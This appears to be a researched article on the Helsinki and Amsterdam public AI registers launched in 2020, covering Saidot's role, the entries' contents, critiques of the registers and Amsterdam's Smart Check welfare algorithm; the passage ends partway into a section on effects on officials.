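# Saidot, Veera Siivonen and the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers of 2020

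## Who built the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers, and what was Veera Siivonen's part?

An AI register is a public list describing the AI systems that an organisation uses. On 28 September 2020, the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam each opened one as a public website. Helsinki calls its site an AI register and Amsterdam calls its site an algorithm register, but the two sites share a design. Each system has a page, called an entry, that explains in plain language what the system does and gives contact details for questions. Both sites ran on a platform from Saidot, a Finnish company whose founder and chief executive, Meeri Haataja, spoke for it in public.

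No record shows that Veera Siivonen helped build or launch either register, although people often connect her with them. She worked elsewhere in 2020, and company filings list her at Saidot, where she ran the commercial side, only from 2023 to 2025.

Both cities defined AI broadly. Amsterdam's definition covers any software that predicts, decides or advises, whether it learns from data or uses ordinary statistics and data analysis, according to The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities*, a newsletter item from the time of the launch. Helsinki also included simple programs that residents might consider AI even if experts would not. The City of Helsinki's introductory page, *Get to know AI Register*, calls the register "a window" into the systems the city uses and invites residents to send feedback.

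### Why cities wanted registers in 2020

By 2020 governments were using software to sort complaints, check parked cars and decide which suspected frauds an official should look at first. Two recent episodes had shown that outsiders could learn little about these systems.

The Dutch national government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil-society groups and two private individuals sued the state over it, a trade union confederation joined them, and in February 2020 they won. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the Hague District Court's summary of its judgment, explains that Article 8 of the convention protects private life and requires a state that intrudes on it to strike a fair balance between the intrusion and the public benefit. The court weighed privacy against the need to fight fraud and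 found that the SyRI law failed this test. It called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and the law lost its binding effect.

When the registers opened, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the court had stopped SyRI because it discriminated against immigrants and people in low-income households. The court's summary gives a different reason, which is that nobody outside could see or check the system. A public list partly addresses that complaint, though it does nothing directly about discrimination.

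The other episode took place in New York, the first US jurisdiction to set up a task force on government use of automated decision systems, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019) by the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. The city council passed the law in 2017, and the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force published its official report in November 2019. City agencies, accustomed to keeping their vendors' technology secret, would not give the members even a basic list of the automated systems already in use, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Meredith Whittaker, a former member of the task force and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the report "could have been written without a task force convened".

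New York then created an algorithms officer post. Rashida Richardson, who edited *Confronting Black Boxes* (a rival account of the process), thought the post was mostly for show. A city with a register instead publishes the basic list, or at least begins one, before anyone debates rules for automated decisions.

Linda van de Fliert, an innovation officer at the City of Amsterdam, told the Dutch technology site Silicon Canals that the city had started work on its register at the end of 2019. That was before the SyRI judgment and at about the time of the New York report, so these failures alone do not explain why the cities built the registers. She and Ger Baron, Amsterdam's chief technology officer, traced the idea to a digital agenda that the city had presented three years before the launch. The agenda set conditions for the algorithms Amsterdam would buy, and having asked suppliers to be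 open, the city decided that it should be open too. The court case and the New York failure explain why other people paid attention to the registers.

### The launch

The two cities presented their registers at the Next Generation Internet Policy Summit, an online conference that the European Commission and the City of Amsterdam helped organise. Both sites were beta versions, and the cities wanted comments on them.

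Both registers were very short. The Next Web (2020) counted five entries for Helsinki: four chatbots and a system for managing the city library's collection. Wray (2020) reported the next day, in *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*, that the chatbots recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam had three entries. One system checked whether people had paid to park. Another sent residents' reports about problems in public space to the right department. The third helped officials decide which reports of possible illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. By December Amsterdam had four entries and Helsinki still had five, according to *AI registers*, an article by the industry analyst Modjeska (2020).

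Touria Meliani, a deputy mayor of Amsterdam, described a joint mission to help people understand algorithms. Pasi Rautio, who managed data and AI projects for Helsinki, said that wide use of AI depended on residents' trust, which the city wanted to earn through openness. In Teivainen's account, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers*, Helsinki's mayor, Jan Vapaavuori, spoke mainly about the better services that AI could bring.

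The Helsinki and Amsterdam registers may well have been the first of their kind, since none of the press reports names an earlier example. The Next Web reported that no city in the world had done this before, and VentureBeat put the two among the first major cities to do so. Wray wrote more cautiously that the registers were "thought to be" the first, which is the safer wording. They opened in 2020, although Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), a Dutch government article, gives 2019, the year Amsterdam began the work.

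### Who did what

Press reports of the launch are imprecise about who built the registers. The Next Web said Saidot developed both, while Wray and Teivainen said it implemented them. On its introductory page, the city of Helsinki tells residents that "we developed the Helsinki AI Register". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because different people supplied different parts of the registers.

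The cities decided what to include in the registers. Baron said that Amsterdam had picked three uses of algorithms that were "very visible and affect everyone in Amsterdam". Van de Fliert said, more practically, that the three made a good mix for a trial. They came from different fields of city work and, though fairly complex, gave the city plenty of information to publish. The city had already documented a lot of code for one of them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, while another used software from an outside supplier.

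The cities were also responsible for the content of the entries. An entry covers details such as the datasets behind a system and the point at which a civil servant steps in, which a platform vendor could learn only from the department that runs the system. This fits Baron's account of the effect on his own staff, that publication forces the city to apply "a certain level of hygiene in our code".

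Saidot supplied the software. SoftwareReviews' *AI Registers*, another version of Modjeska's article, lists a backend platform where a client's staff record information about each system, the register itself, and an interface for publishing it, which Saidot hosted. The platform came with templates for the information, which a client could adapt to its own sector. Saidot also shaped how the pages presented information. The Shift's *It's Not Skynet, But…*, a 2021 piece by a communications manager at Taiste, a firm that had Saidot as a customer, says that a visitor first sees what a system is for and what data it needs, and has to look further for the technical detail. Modjeska is also favourable to Saidot, since her article ends by recommending the product, but there is little reason to doubt either writer on what the software consisted of.

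The white paper that accompanied the launch, *Public AI Registers*, was joint work. Amsterdam Smart City, an innovation platform in the city, lists van de Fliert for Amsterdam, Rautio for Helsinki and Haataja for Saidot as its authors. SoftwareReviews attributes it to Saidot, and Silicon Canals credits van de Fliert with writing it. *Public AI Registers* explains the idea of a register and what information it should contain, and urges other governments to adopt the idea.

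It is harder to trace what the cities paid Saidot, if anything. None of the launch reports mentions a contract, a price or a tender. SoftwareReviews lists both cities among Saidot's "customers and partners", without specifying which they were. *Saidot controls the risks of AI technology*, published on Helsinki's own business site, MyHelsinki, calls the city a customer but doesn't say what it bought. The only pricing on record is an offer Saidot made to all public-sector organisations, open until the end of 2020, of a free year on its backend system. It is not known whether Helsinki and Amsterdam had similar terms. Amsterdam did spend money on running its register in later years, since Digital Government lists lower management costs, without a figure, as one benefit of the city's move to the national register in 2025.

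### Saidot and Meeri Haataja

Saidot was founded in 2018 and is based in Espoo, next to Helsinki, according to the startup news site EU-Startups. Haataja had previously worked as a data scientist in telecommunications and then spent years as a consultant at Accenture, according to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre on the internet and society where she became an affiliate in 2019. Just before Saidot, she led AI strategy at OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, along with its preparations for the EU's data protection law.

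Haataja chaired the ethics working group of Finland's national AI programme, which delivered its final report in March 2019. In that post she started a national challenge in which more than 70 organisations committed to using AI ethically and to defining principles for doing so. She also chaired an initiative at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, to create ethics certificates for autonomous systems.

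This helps to explain why her company ended up making registers. Modjeska complained that there were "literally hundreds of documents" on AI ethics but no practical tool for transparency. Haataja gave much the same reason for founding Saidot. She saw that transparency mattered and was frustrated at "not being able to find too many meaningful ways to act on it". A register gives an organisation that has committed to openness a specific way to practise it.

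In 2020 Haataja was the person at Saidot whom journalists and analysts quoted on the registers. She acknowledged a limitation, telling The Batch that city departments were taking part voluntarily, "for building and retaining trust with their citizens". No law required them to list their systems, so the registers would not be complete. Saidot continued to work for Helsinki after the launch, and in the summer of 2021 it was a subcontractor to the city's education division in a policy research project with the Berkman Klein Center.

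### Veera Siivonen at Saidot, 2023–2025

The best evidence for Siivonen's career is her CV, which is attached to a formal release from Terveystalo, a large Finnish private healthcare company. Terveystalo is listed on the Helsinki stock exchange and announces changes in its executive team through such releases.

According to Terveystalo's *Veera Siivonen, CV*, she was marketing director of the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* in 2018, the year Saidot was founded. In 2020 she moved from the media group Sanoma to Terveystalo, where she became senior vice president for marketing, brand and communications. It is unclear from the CV, which gives only years, whether Sanoma or Terveystalo employed her on the day the registers opened, but her employer was not Saidot.

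She went on to run Terveystalo's consumer business. In October 2022 Terveystalo (2022) announced a reorganisation that would change the role of that business, and said that Siivonen had decided to leave. The new executive team took over on 1 November. Her CV lists the Terveystalo job into 2023, perhaps because she stayed employed for a while after leaving the team, and lists Saidot from the same year. Terveystalo's *Veera Siivonen appointed Senior Vice President of Digital Care* (2025), released on 19 December 2025, states that she had been Saidot's chief commercial officer since 2023. It announces her return to Terveystalo to lead a new organisation for its digital doctor and nurse services and its AI care products.

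People most likely connect Siivonen with the events of 2020 because of her title. The CV lists her as "Co-founder and CCO" of Saidot, and a reader who knows that the company dates from 2018 and supplied the registers in 2020 will naturally assume that a co-founder was there for both. But the same line of the CV has her starting in 2023, and the release it accompanies leaves "co-founder" out. Saidot's publicity didn't use the word at first either. When the company raised money in October 2023, both EU-Startups and Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation* gave her title as "Chief Commercial Officer and Partner" and Haataja's as "CEO and Founder". By late 2024 an interviewer was introducing Siivonen as the co-founder. Companies sometimes give that title to a senior partner who arrives later, and something similar may have happened here, so the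 title isn't evidence that she was at Saidot from the start.

When Siivonen joined Saidot, it was selling AI governance software, a broader product than registers. Its 2023 funding round raised €1.75 million, of which €1.5 million came from two investment firms, Crowberry Capital and Ventic, and the rest from the public funding agency Business Finland. Saidot planned to spend the money on selling its software across Europe and on new tools for customers who used generative AI. It already had clients in business and government, including the Scottish Government. In her statement on the round, Siivonen said the company had built a strong connection with the investors and that she hoped to make Saidot the "go-to partner for AI governance and alignment".

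A year later, around Slush, Helsinki's annual start-up conference, Nordic Startup News interviewed her for *The Slush Chronicles*, mostly about the EU AI Act. This European law places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses. She expected smaller companies to struggle with the cost of compliance, and said they could also lose their reputation if they failed to comply. She doubted that every member state would apply the rules in the same way, which she saw as a potential weakness. She was less worried that the law would hold Europe back against the United States and China, because it regulates only some uses of AI and the main American companies had signalled that they would comply. She saw Europe's shortage of resources for building top models as a real constraint.

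The interview also covers an October 2024 publicity campaign in which Saidot sent six-fingered gloves to Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Ursula von der Leyen and Scarlett Johansson. The extra finger stood for AI risks that people overlook, such as biased results, copyright infringement and invented facts. Neither the funding statement nor the interview mentions the city registers, and no other public remark by Siivonen about them or about public-sector transparency has been found.

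## What do the registers tell residents about a city's AI systems?

Each entry begins with a few paragraphs on what the system does and why the city uses it. Below that, readers can open separate sections on the data, the operating logic and the human checks.

The City of Helsinki's entry for its *Parking chatbot* begins with an overview, which explains that the chatbot answers parking questions on the city's website and links to it. The contact details list the department, a named person, an email address, a phone number and the outside supplier, IBM. Readers can then expand five headings for more detail. At the bottom, the city asks whether the information was useful.

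The registers give limited technical information, as Modjeska noted, though she thought a reader could probably get more by writing to the contact. The philosopher Floridi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, approved of the feedback channel, which invites comments on systems the city has already built, but he thought residents should also have a say while the city is still planning a system.

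### The eight kinds of information, in one entry

The 2020 white paper calls for governments to publish eight kinds of information about all their algorithmic systems. The City of Amsterdam lists them in its summary of the paper: purpose and impacts, accountability, datasets, data processing, explainability, human oversight, risks and how the city limits them, and non-discrimination. Under the paper's proposal, the record would serve auditors and public debate as well as individual residents, and would cover a system's whole life, until the city dismantles it.

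Amsterdam's algorithm for reports of illegal holiday rentals is a good test case because it can affect whether an inspector visits someone's home. Amsterdam now publishes in the Dutch government's national Algorithm Register, where the current entry, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, was last changed on 10 September 2025. This register has its own headings, so some of the eight kinds of information have no separate field.

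**Purpose and impacts** covers why the city uses a system and whom it affects. Amsterdam's entry on holiday rentals is more specific about purpose than impacts. People may rent out a home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year and to at most four people, and they must notify the city. When neighbours or rental platforms report a suspected breach, the algorithm estimates how likely it is that the home is illegally let. Enforcement staff cannot investigate every report at once, so they start with the most likely cases. The entry states that the algorithm may move a report up or down the queue, but gives no number of reports, investigations or fines.

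For **accountability**, or who answers for the system, the entry gives only a general address for all questions about algorithms. It mentions the enforcement department whose staff use the tool but no responsible official, so a resident learns less about who is responsible than from Helsinki's page about a parking chatbot.

The **datasets** section is the most detailed part, and it shows residents which records about their household the city consults. The algorithm learned from five years of holiday rental cases. From the population register it takes the occupants' names and dates of birth, the dates they moved in or out, and any date of death. From the buildings register it takes details including the type of dwelling, the floor area, and the number of rooms and floors. The case file adds whether the report was anonymous, what investigators found and why they closed the case.

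**Data processing** covers how the system turns data into a result. Amsterdam used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from past cases. Each tree sorts a case through a series of splits to reach an estimate, and the risk score is the average of those estimates. The city computes a score only when a new report comes in, so it does not scan every home. The entry also discusses overfitting, which happens when a model fits past cases so closely that it does badly on new ones. The developers studied how many layers the trees could have before they overfit, but the entry doesn't give the number they chose or any measure of how well the resulting model performed.

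**Explainability** means being able to find out why the system gave a particular result. The city uses SHAP, a public method that shows how much each indicator raised or lowered a score. Staff see this breakdown next to the score. The entry mentions no way for the person under investigation to see it.

The section on human oversight is also specific about what people do and what they leave to the software. An inspector and a project enforcer decide whether a rental is illegal after desk research, a visit and a debriefing with colleagues. To keep staff from trusting the algorithm's score too much, the city has appointed someone to monitor the algorithm, written work instructions and put staff through a workshop. The city acknowledges in the entry that the algorithm has "a substantial influence" on the order in which staff handle reports.

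The entry is vague about risks and their mitigation. It mentions "several measures" against risk scores based on chance but describes only one, a continuous evaluation during a pilot phase before the system goes into operation. It leaves out what the evaluation found, which is strange because the city has already retired the system. It also doesn't explain why the city retired it.

This version has no field for **non-discrimination**, meaning whether the system treats groups of people differently. Amsterdam's register did cover it in 2020, according to Silicon Canals. The omission matters because the data include names, which can hint at a person's origins, and dates of birth. It is unclear from the entry whether the model uses names to compute the score or staff only need them to identify the occupants. By contrast, the Algorithm Register entry for a related Amsterdam model, which looked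 for illegal subletting of social housing, mentions that experts checked the model's indicators for bias.

Even the system's age is uncertain. The national entry gives its start date as July 2022, but Onrust, in *The Papers*, a 2021 podcast episode that drew on Amsterdam's original register, dates the start of the trial to 1 July 2020. The later date might mark the end of the trial, or it may just be when someone filled in the forms, since the subletting model, which the city began developing in 2020, has the same July 2022 date.

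Helsinki's parking chatbot is much less consequential, and its entry is in some ways more candid. The city explains under non-discrimination that the chatbot works in Finnish, Swedish and English, and that it can't correct spelling mistakes, which may put off people who are not native speakers. The city acknowledges under risks that wrong advice could lead to a parking fine, and explains how to claim the money back. The entry has no heading for explainability.

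Much of the text is standard wording, though. The City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, the entry for a retired assistant called Urho that answered questions about outdoor activities, repeats most of the parking entry word for word. Readers have to compare the two pages line by line to find small differences, such as that the city deleted Urho's conversation logs after 30 days but keeps the parking chatbot's for six months.

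### Code, error rates, suppliers, costs and bias tests

A resident or journalist who wants to check a system needs more specific information. Of this, Helsinki routinely discloses only the supplier, which has its own field. Helsinki's parking entry lists IBM, the product (Watson Assistant) and the location of the data centre (Frankfurt). Amsterdam's holiday rental entry presents the algorithm as the city's own work.

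The registers include source code less often than other details. Silicon Canals reported that Amsterdam planned in 2020 to link to the code where possible, or to outline the process in pseudo-code. The city's current holiday rental entry links to the publicly available code for SHAP, but not to the code for its own model. The two Helsinki chatbot entries have no code.

None of these three entries gives an error rate, a cost or the result of a bias test. The lack of error rates is the hardest to excuse, because Helsinki evidently has the figures. According to its parking entry, the city regularly records the share of questions that the chatbot answers correctly, but the entry doesn't include that share. Nobody outside the city government can tell whether the holiday rental algorithm was any good without knowing how often a high score led inspectors to an illegal rental, compared with reports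 that staff picked in order of arrival.

The national register also has a field for impact assessments, which are formal studies of a system's effects on privacy or other rights. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page listed 61 entries on 21 April 2026, and the field was empty in 33 of them. Many of those 33 describe minor tools, such as software for modelling groundwater. But Amsterdam had classed 32 of the 61 as "impactful", and the field was also empty in 11 of these, including the entry for the holiday rental algorithm. An assessment may still exist when the field is empty, but readers have to look for it elsewhere. The holiday rental entry, for example, links to a document under a neighbouring heading.

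### Which systems the cities listed

The registers opened with eight systems. *Amsterdam and Helsinki Launch Algorithm and AI Register*, by Katia B., names them, and TheMayor.EU describes what each one did. The last column shows each system's status on 8 September 2026 for Helsinki and 21 April 2026 for Amsterdam.

| City | System at launch | What it does | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Parking chatbot | Answers questions about parking | Listed |
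| Helsinki | Maternity clinic chatbot, NeRo | Answers questions from maternity clinic clients | Gone from the list; a newer chatbot, Hester, covers the subject |
| Helsinki | Health centre chatbot | Answers questions about health services | Gone from the list; Hester covers the subject |
| Helsinki | Obotti | Recommends books at Oodi, the central library | Listed |
| Helsinki | Intelligent material management system | Manages the movement of 1.8 million library items between branches | Listed |
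| Amsterdam | Automated parking control | Reads number plates from camera cars and checks them against a national parking database | In use |
| Amsterdam | Reports about public space | Picks out words such as "waste" and sends the report to the right department | In use |
| Amsterdam | Holiday rental housing fraud risk | Ranks reports of suspected illegal rentals | Out of use |

The choice of systems depended partly on what each city counted as AI. The City of Helsinki counts a system as AI if it takes in information about its surroundings and works towards a goal "without a need for continuous guidance". Amsterdam's register starts from the word "algorithm". *Algorithm register municipality of Amsterdam*, a research project page from Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, defines an algorithm as a fixed set of rules or steps that a computer follows. Taken literally, that covers nearly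 all software, but Amsterdam's working definition in 2020 was limited to software that predicts, decides or advises.

Helsinki defines AI more narrowly than Amsterdam does, but it hasn't applied its definition strictly. Several chatbots in its register follow scripts and give answers that staff wrote in advance, and many engineers would hesitate to call them AI. Including them fits the city's 2020 decision to list whatever residents might take for AI. Amsterdam's broad definition has affected its register more than Helsinki's narrow one has. By April 2026 Amsterdam's register included a ground rent calculator, a model of boat traffic on the canals and an application form that can award a benefit automatically, as well as ChatAmsterdam, a generative AI assistant for city staff.

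Registration was voluntary, so departments could leave systems out without breaking any rule. This probably shaped the lists more than any definition of AI did. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) describes the registers as opt-in and notes that the early entries included nothing from welfare or law enforcement. The registers also covered only the cities' own systems. Amsterdam's entry on parking control, for example, left out the scanning cars that private companies drove through the same streets.

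When the registers were new, they had eight entries, while DataEthics.eu's *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* put the number of AI projects under way in the two cities at more than thirty. Some of those projects may not have been in service yet. Amsterdam told visitors in a notice on the site that its register was still under development and did not yet contain every algorithm the city used. Ger Baron wanted the register to include all of them eventually, and told Silicon Canals that there weren't that many yet.

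Helsinki makes a bolder claim in *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, which presents the register as a constantly updated view of all the AI systems in use. This is hard to believe because the list consists almost entirely of chatbots. In *Does your city use AI*, an article by the British law firm Burges Salmon, Pasi Rautio mentioned one practical difficulty when he discussed which systems belonged in the register, which is that almost 40,000 people work for the city. With a workforce that size and no duty to report, a central team can easily miss a tool that one department has bought.

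### The registers in 2026

The two registers have diverged. Amsterdam moved to the national Algorithm Register in 2025, and its list has grown a great deal. It had 61 entries on 21 April 2026, and the register's *Dashboard* showed 69 on 5 June. Of the 61 in April, the city had marked 11 as out of use and 5 as in development, which leaves 45 in use.

These numbers are only a rough guide to how much AI the city uses, because Amsterdam decides what counts as one entry. Another city might have described number-plate recognition and the recognition of shapes in camera images on one page, but Amsterdam listed them separately in the Algorithm Register on the grounds that they process personal data to different extents.

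Amsterdam updates its entries, apparently in bursts. In the April list, 58 of the 61 entries had last changed between 9 and 17 September 2025, which looks like one big revision after the move. The parking control entry, one of the original three, last changed on 13 July 2026, according to the Algorithm Register. The move has made the entries worse for readers of English, because the national register translates the Dutch text by machine. For example, the entry on the retractable bollards that close off streets is titled "pollen and barriers".

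Helsinki still has its own site, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, which had nine entries on 8 September 2026, four more than in 2020. Eight are chatbots and the ninth is the library system. One of the nine, Urho, remains listed with a note that the service is no longer in use. This fits the white paper's proposal that a register also serve as an archive, and it lets former users check what happened to their conversations.

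It is harder to tell when Helsinki last updated the rest. The parking and Urho entries, unlike Amsterdam's, are undated, and some of the text is clearly out of date. For instance, the description of the library system gives May 2019 as the start of service but still describes the system as "in the deployment phase".

Saidot's platform no longer carries Amsterdam's current entries, which are now in the national register, a government site. It is unclear whether the company still supplies the platform for Helsinki's register. The City of Helsinki's *Accessibility statement* names the City Executive Office as the site's administrator and doesn't mention Saidot, but it dates from September 2020, when the site did run on Saidot's platform.

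## Do the registers help residents hold a city to account?

The 2020 white paper, written by people from Saidot and the two cities, argues for registers from the premise that citizens are entitled to judge what their government does. Algorithms now do part of the government's work, and citizens can't judge that part unless the government publishes information about it that they can understand. The paper argues that this information also lets citizens take part in decisions about how the city uses algorithms, and that the openness should build trust.

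The City of Amsterdam (2021) invited residents, in a catalogue description of its register, to give feedback and so "participate in building human-centered algorithms". The launch announcement, which Floridi quotes, committed Helsinki and Amsterdam to running AI on the same principles of responsibility, transparency and security as their other activities.

If residents may ask how inspectors choose which homes to visit, it is hard to dispute that they may still ask when software makes part of the choice. But a register helps them hold the city to account only if they find it and learn something useful from it, and if the city has some reason to respond when they object.

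### Floridi and his critics

Floridi published his assessment less than a month after the launch. He liked the registers largely because they made AI look ordinary. He compared AI to a utility such as gas or water, except that it supplies "a new form of mindless agency" for problems that would otherwise take human intelligence and a lot of time. Cities already run ordinary services under tested rules, and he thought AI could fit within them. He found this refreshing after so many codes and declarations of AI ethics. He also hoped that cities would tell each other which systems worked and avoid repeating the same mistakes.

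He argued that a register can work even if nobody reads it. "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers," he wrote, because knowing that someone may be watching is enough to improve what officials do. If he is right, the case for registers depends much less on whether residents read them. Saidot presented openness as a way to build trust, which he considered sensible but perhaps insufficient. He also wanted residents to have a say at the planning stage and their feedback to have "some real teeth".

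Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied in 2021 that he had romanticised the registers. Besides the small number of entries, they objected that a list of chatbots and parking cameras makes a city's use of AI look harmless, when the systems that have hurt people are mostly in welfare and policing. They pointed out that Dutch police had tried out facial recognition in the same places where Amsterdam was experimenting with crowd monitoring, but the city's entry didn't mention the police trials. The city also bought data from companies that ran algorithms in public spaces. Residents therefore couldn't rely on the register to find out which systems were watching their streets.

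In 2021, Amsterdam's council introduced a duty to report sensors, separate from the register. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening meldingsplicht sensoren* (2021) defines a sensor broadly enough to include a scanning camera, so the duty may fill part of this gap.

Cath and Jansen also had a recent national scandal in mind. In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families went into debt, some fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. When Floridi wrote of freeing people from the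 fear that "Terminator might be coming", Cath and Jansen answered that Dutch people's fears were about the state.

They doubted that a register would have exposed SyRI, the fraud detection system that the Hague court stopped, because the government had been too secretive about it to be likely to register it or any similar system. They also expected the most sensitive systems to stay out of the city registers in future.

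Cath and Jansen's other main objection was that if a city registers a system after deciding to use it, residents can comment on how it works but have no say in whether the city should use it. They linked this to a "just do it" culture in Dutch government, in which officials deploy a system first and ask for forgiveness later.

They used the phrase "ethics theater" for exaggerated praise of such limited measures, by analogy with security theatre, which is visible precautions that make people feel safe without making them much safer. They aimed this criticism more at academics who overstated the registers' value than at the city's staff, whom they had found honest about the limitations. They called the registers "a laudable first step" and hoped the experiment would succeed.

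The two sides therefore agree more than their tone suggests, since neither believes that publishing a register is enough to make a city accountable. They disagree about whether people should come to see AI as normal, and about whether the mere possibility of being watched can discipline officials. Cath and Jansen thought that even actual scrutiny often fails, because it falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists.

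### The entries that left Amsterdam's home page

Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's home page between January and August 2021, while Cath and Jansen were writing. They identify only one, a monitor for the pandemic rule that people should stay 1.5 metres apart, and report that its page was still online at its old address. They describe the monitor as gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk, and as a way to enforce the rule.

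This description is probably wrong. Maarten Sukel, the city's AI lead, developed the monitor with his team and explained it in the University of Amsterdam's *ABS PhD student takes to the streets with 1,5 metre monitor* (2021). A webcam filmed passers-by and showed them on a large screen. An existing image recognition model found the people, and the software covered each face with a green, orange or red smiley depending on how close the person stood to others. The team estimated distances from details such as the number of paving stones in the image. Sukel called the monitor "a kind of digital mirror" and said that it stored no data.

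None of this requires analysing how anyone walks. The monitor was also part of an awareness campaign that began at the entrance to the public library, and was not meant to catch offenders. Sukel referred readers to the register and to the source code, which the team had published. The city had therefore been more open about this system than about most.

Cath and Jansen have a stronger complaint about the removal itself, for which they could find no reason. The city may have removed the campaign because it was temporary, but readers shouldn't have to guess. Amsterdam now keeps many retired systems, including a crowd counter, on its list in the national Algorithm Register and labels them "Out of use".

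### Smart Check

Smart Check, Amsterdam's best-known welfare algorithm, is a direct test of the prediction that sensitive systems would stay out of the registers. The city started designing it in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to bother fewer people.

The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, including assets and earlier benefits, after training on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose a type of model whose results people can trace fairly easily, and left out gender, nationality and age. In a first test in May 2022, the model was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch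 applicants equally often.

The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. It was also biased again, this time against women and Dutch nationals. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the project ended in autumn 2024, but the joint investigation's account of the council meeting is more specific.

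Smart Check was in the register. The city submitted it in the spring of 2023, around the start of the pilot, according to the Pulitzer Center story. It isn't clear whether the entry first appeared on the city's own site or on the national one, where it is now. Either way, Cath and Jansen's prediction was too pessimistic in this case, since few city systems are more sensitive than one that looks for errors and fraud among welfare applicants. Amsterdam has also registered its use of cameras to enforce public order, and states in that Algorithm Register entry that it doesn't use facial recognition.

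They were more accurate about timing. The city had worked on Smart Check for about four years before registering it. Council members heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to decide.

More troubling, a resident who relied on the entry today would believe roughly the opposite of what the city found. The Algorithm Register's page, whose machine-translated title is *Researchworthiness*, lists the data and explains that several employees review each flagged application before anyone decides on it. The city also claims three advantages for the model there: it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, it judges better than staff which applications need investigating, and it therefore leads to fewer unnecessary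 investigations. The pilot's results contradicted all three claims. The city last changed the page in September 2025, almost two years after Groot Wassink's announcement, and marked the system as out of use, but it left the claims in place and didn't mention the results.

Outsiders learned the results in other ways. City officials told Lighthouse about the project in 2023, and a reporter filed a public records request for the code and documents, which the city handed over immediately. When privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, its staff ran the reporters' tests themselves and sent back the totals. The city was unusually open, but getting the results still took professional journalists and months of work.

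Welfare recipients also gave their views without the register. The Participation Council, a 15-person advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 they asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, and stopped only when its own pilot went badly and Groot Wassink saw that he would struggle to defend the experiment. In none of the accounts of these events does the register play a part in the decision to stop.

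### Who uses the registers

No visitor numbers have been found for either city's register, nor any count of the feedback residents sent. The national Algorithm Register dashboard counts participating organisations and entries but not readers.

The best evidence on awareness is a survey that Amsterdam's research department ran with Digital Rights House in May 2023. The department sent it to 200 randomly chosen members of an existing panel, and 99 completed it. Of these, 94% had never heard of the algorithm register, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*. The register had by then been online for more than two and a half years. The sample is small, but people who volunteer to answer the city's questionnaires are probably more interested in its affairs than most, so awareness among other residents may well have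 been lower.

Indifference doesn't fully explain why residents didn't know about the register. About 57% cared whether the city used an algorithm to make a decision, and 68% were at least somewhat interested in giving input. When the survey described the register to them, 39% said they would use it and another 45% weren't sure. The largest share, 90%, wanted to be able to contest a decision about themselves if it involved an algorithm.

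That last figure shows a weakness in the white paper's argument. A resident with a grievance starts from a letter or an inspector's visit, and can't use a register to find out whether an algorithm played a part in the decision behind it, because the entries describe systems and don't list individual decisions. One respondent said they would need to know this before they could challenge a decision.

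The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) similarly found that few Dutch regulators were receiving complaints from the public about algorithms. The authority suggested that people might not know enough about where organisations were using them. If so, the lack of complaints is poor evidence that there are no problems.

### The effect on officials

Floridi's claim could hold even if none of these residents visited the site, so testing it requires evidence about civil servants. The closest study is by Esther Nieuwenhuizen of Utrecht University. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, October 2023) presented early results from five registers and 20 interviews she had done, with six managers responsible for registers, seven people at oversight authorities and seven at watchdog groups. The published paper, *Algorithm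 Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025), draws on interviews with 27 people and an analysis of 33 policy documents.

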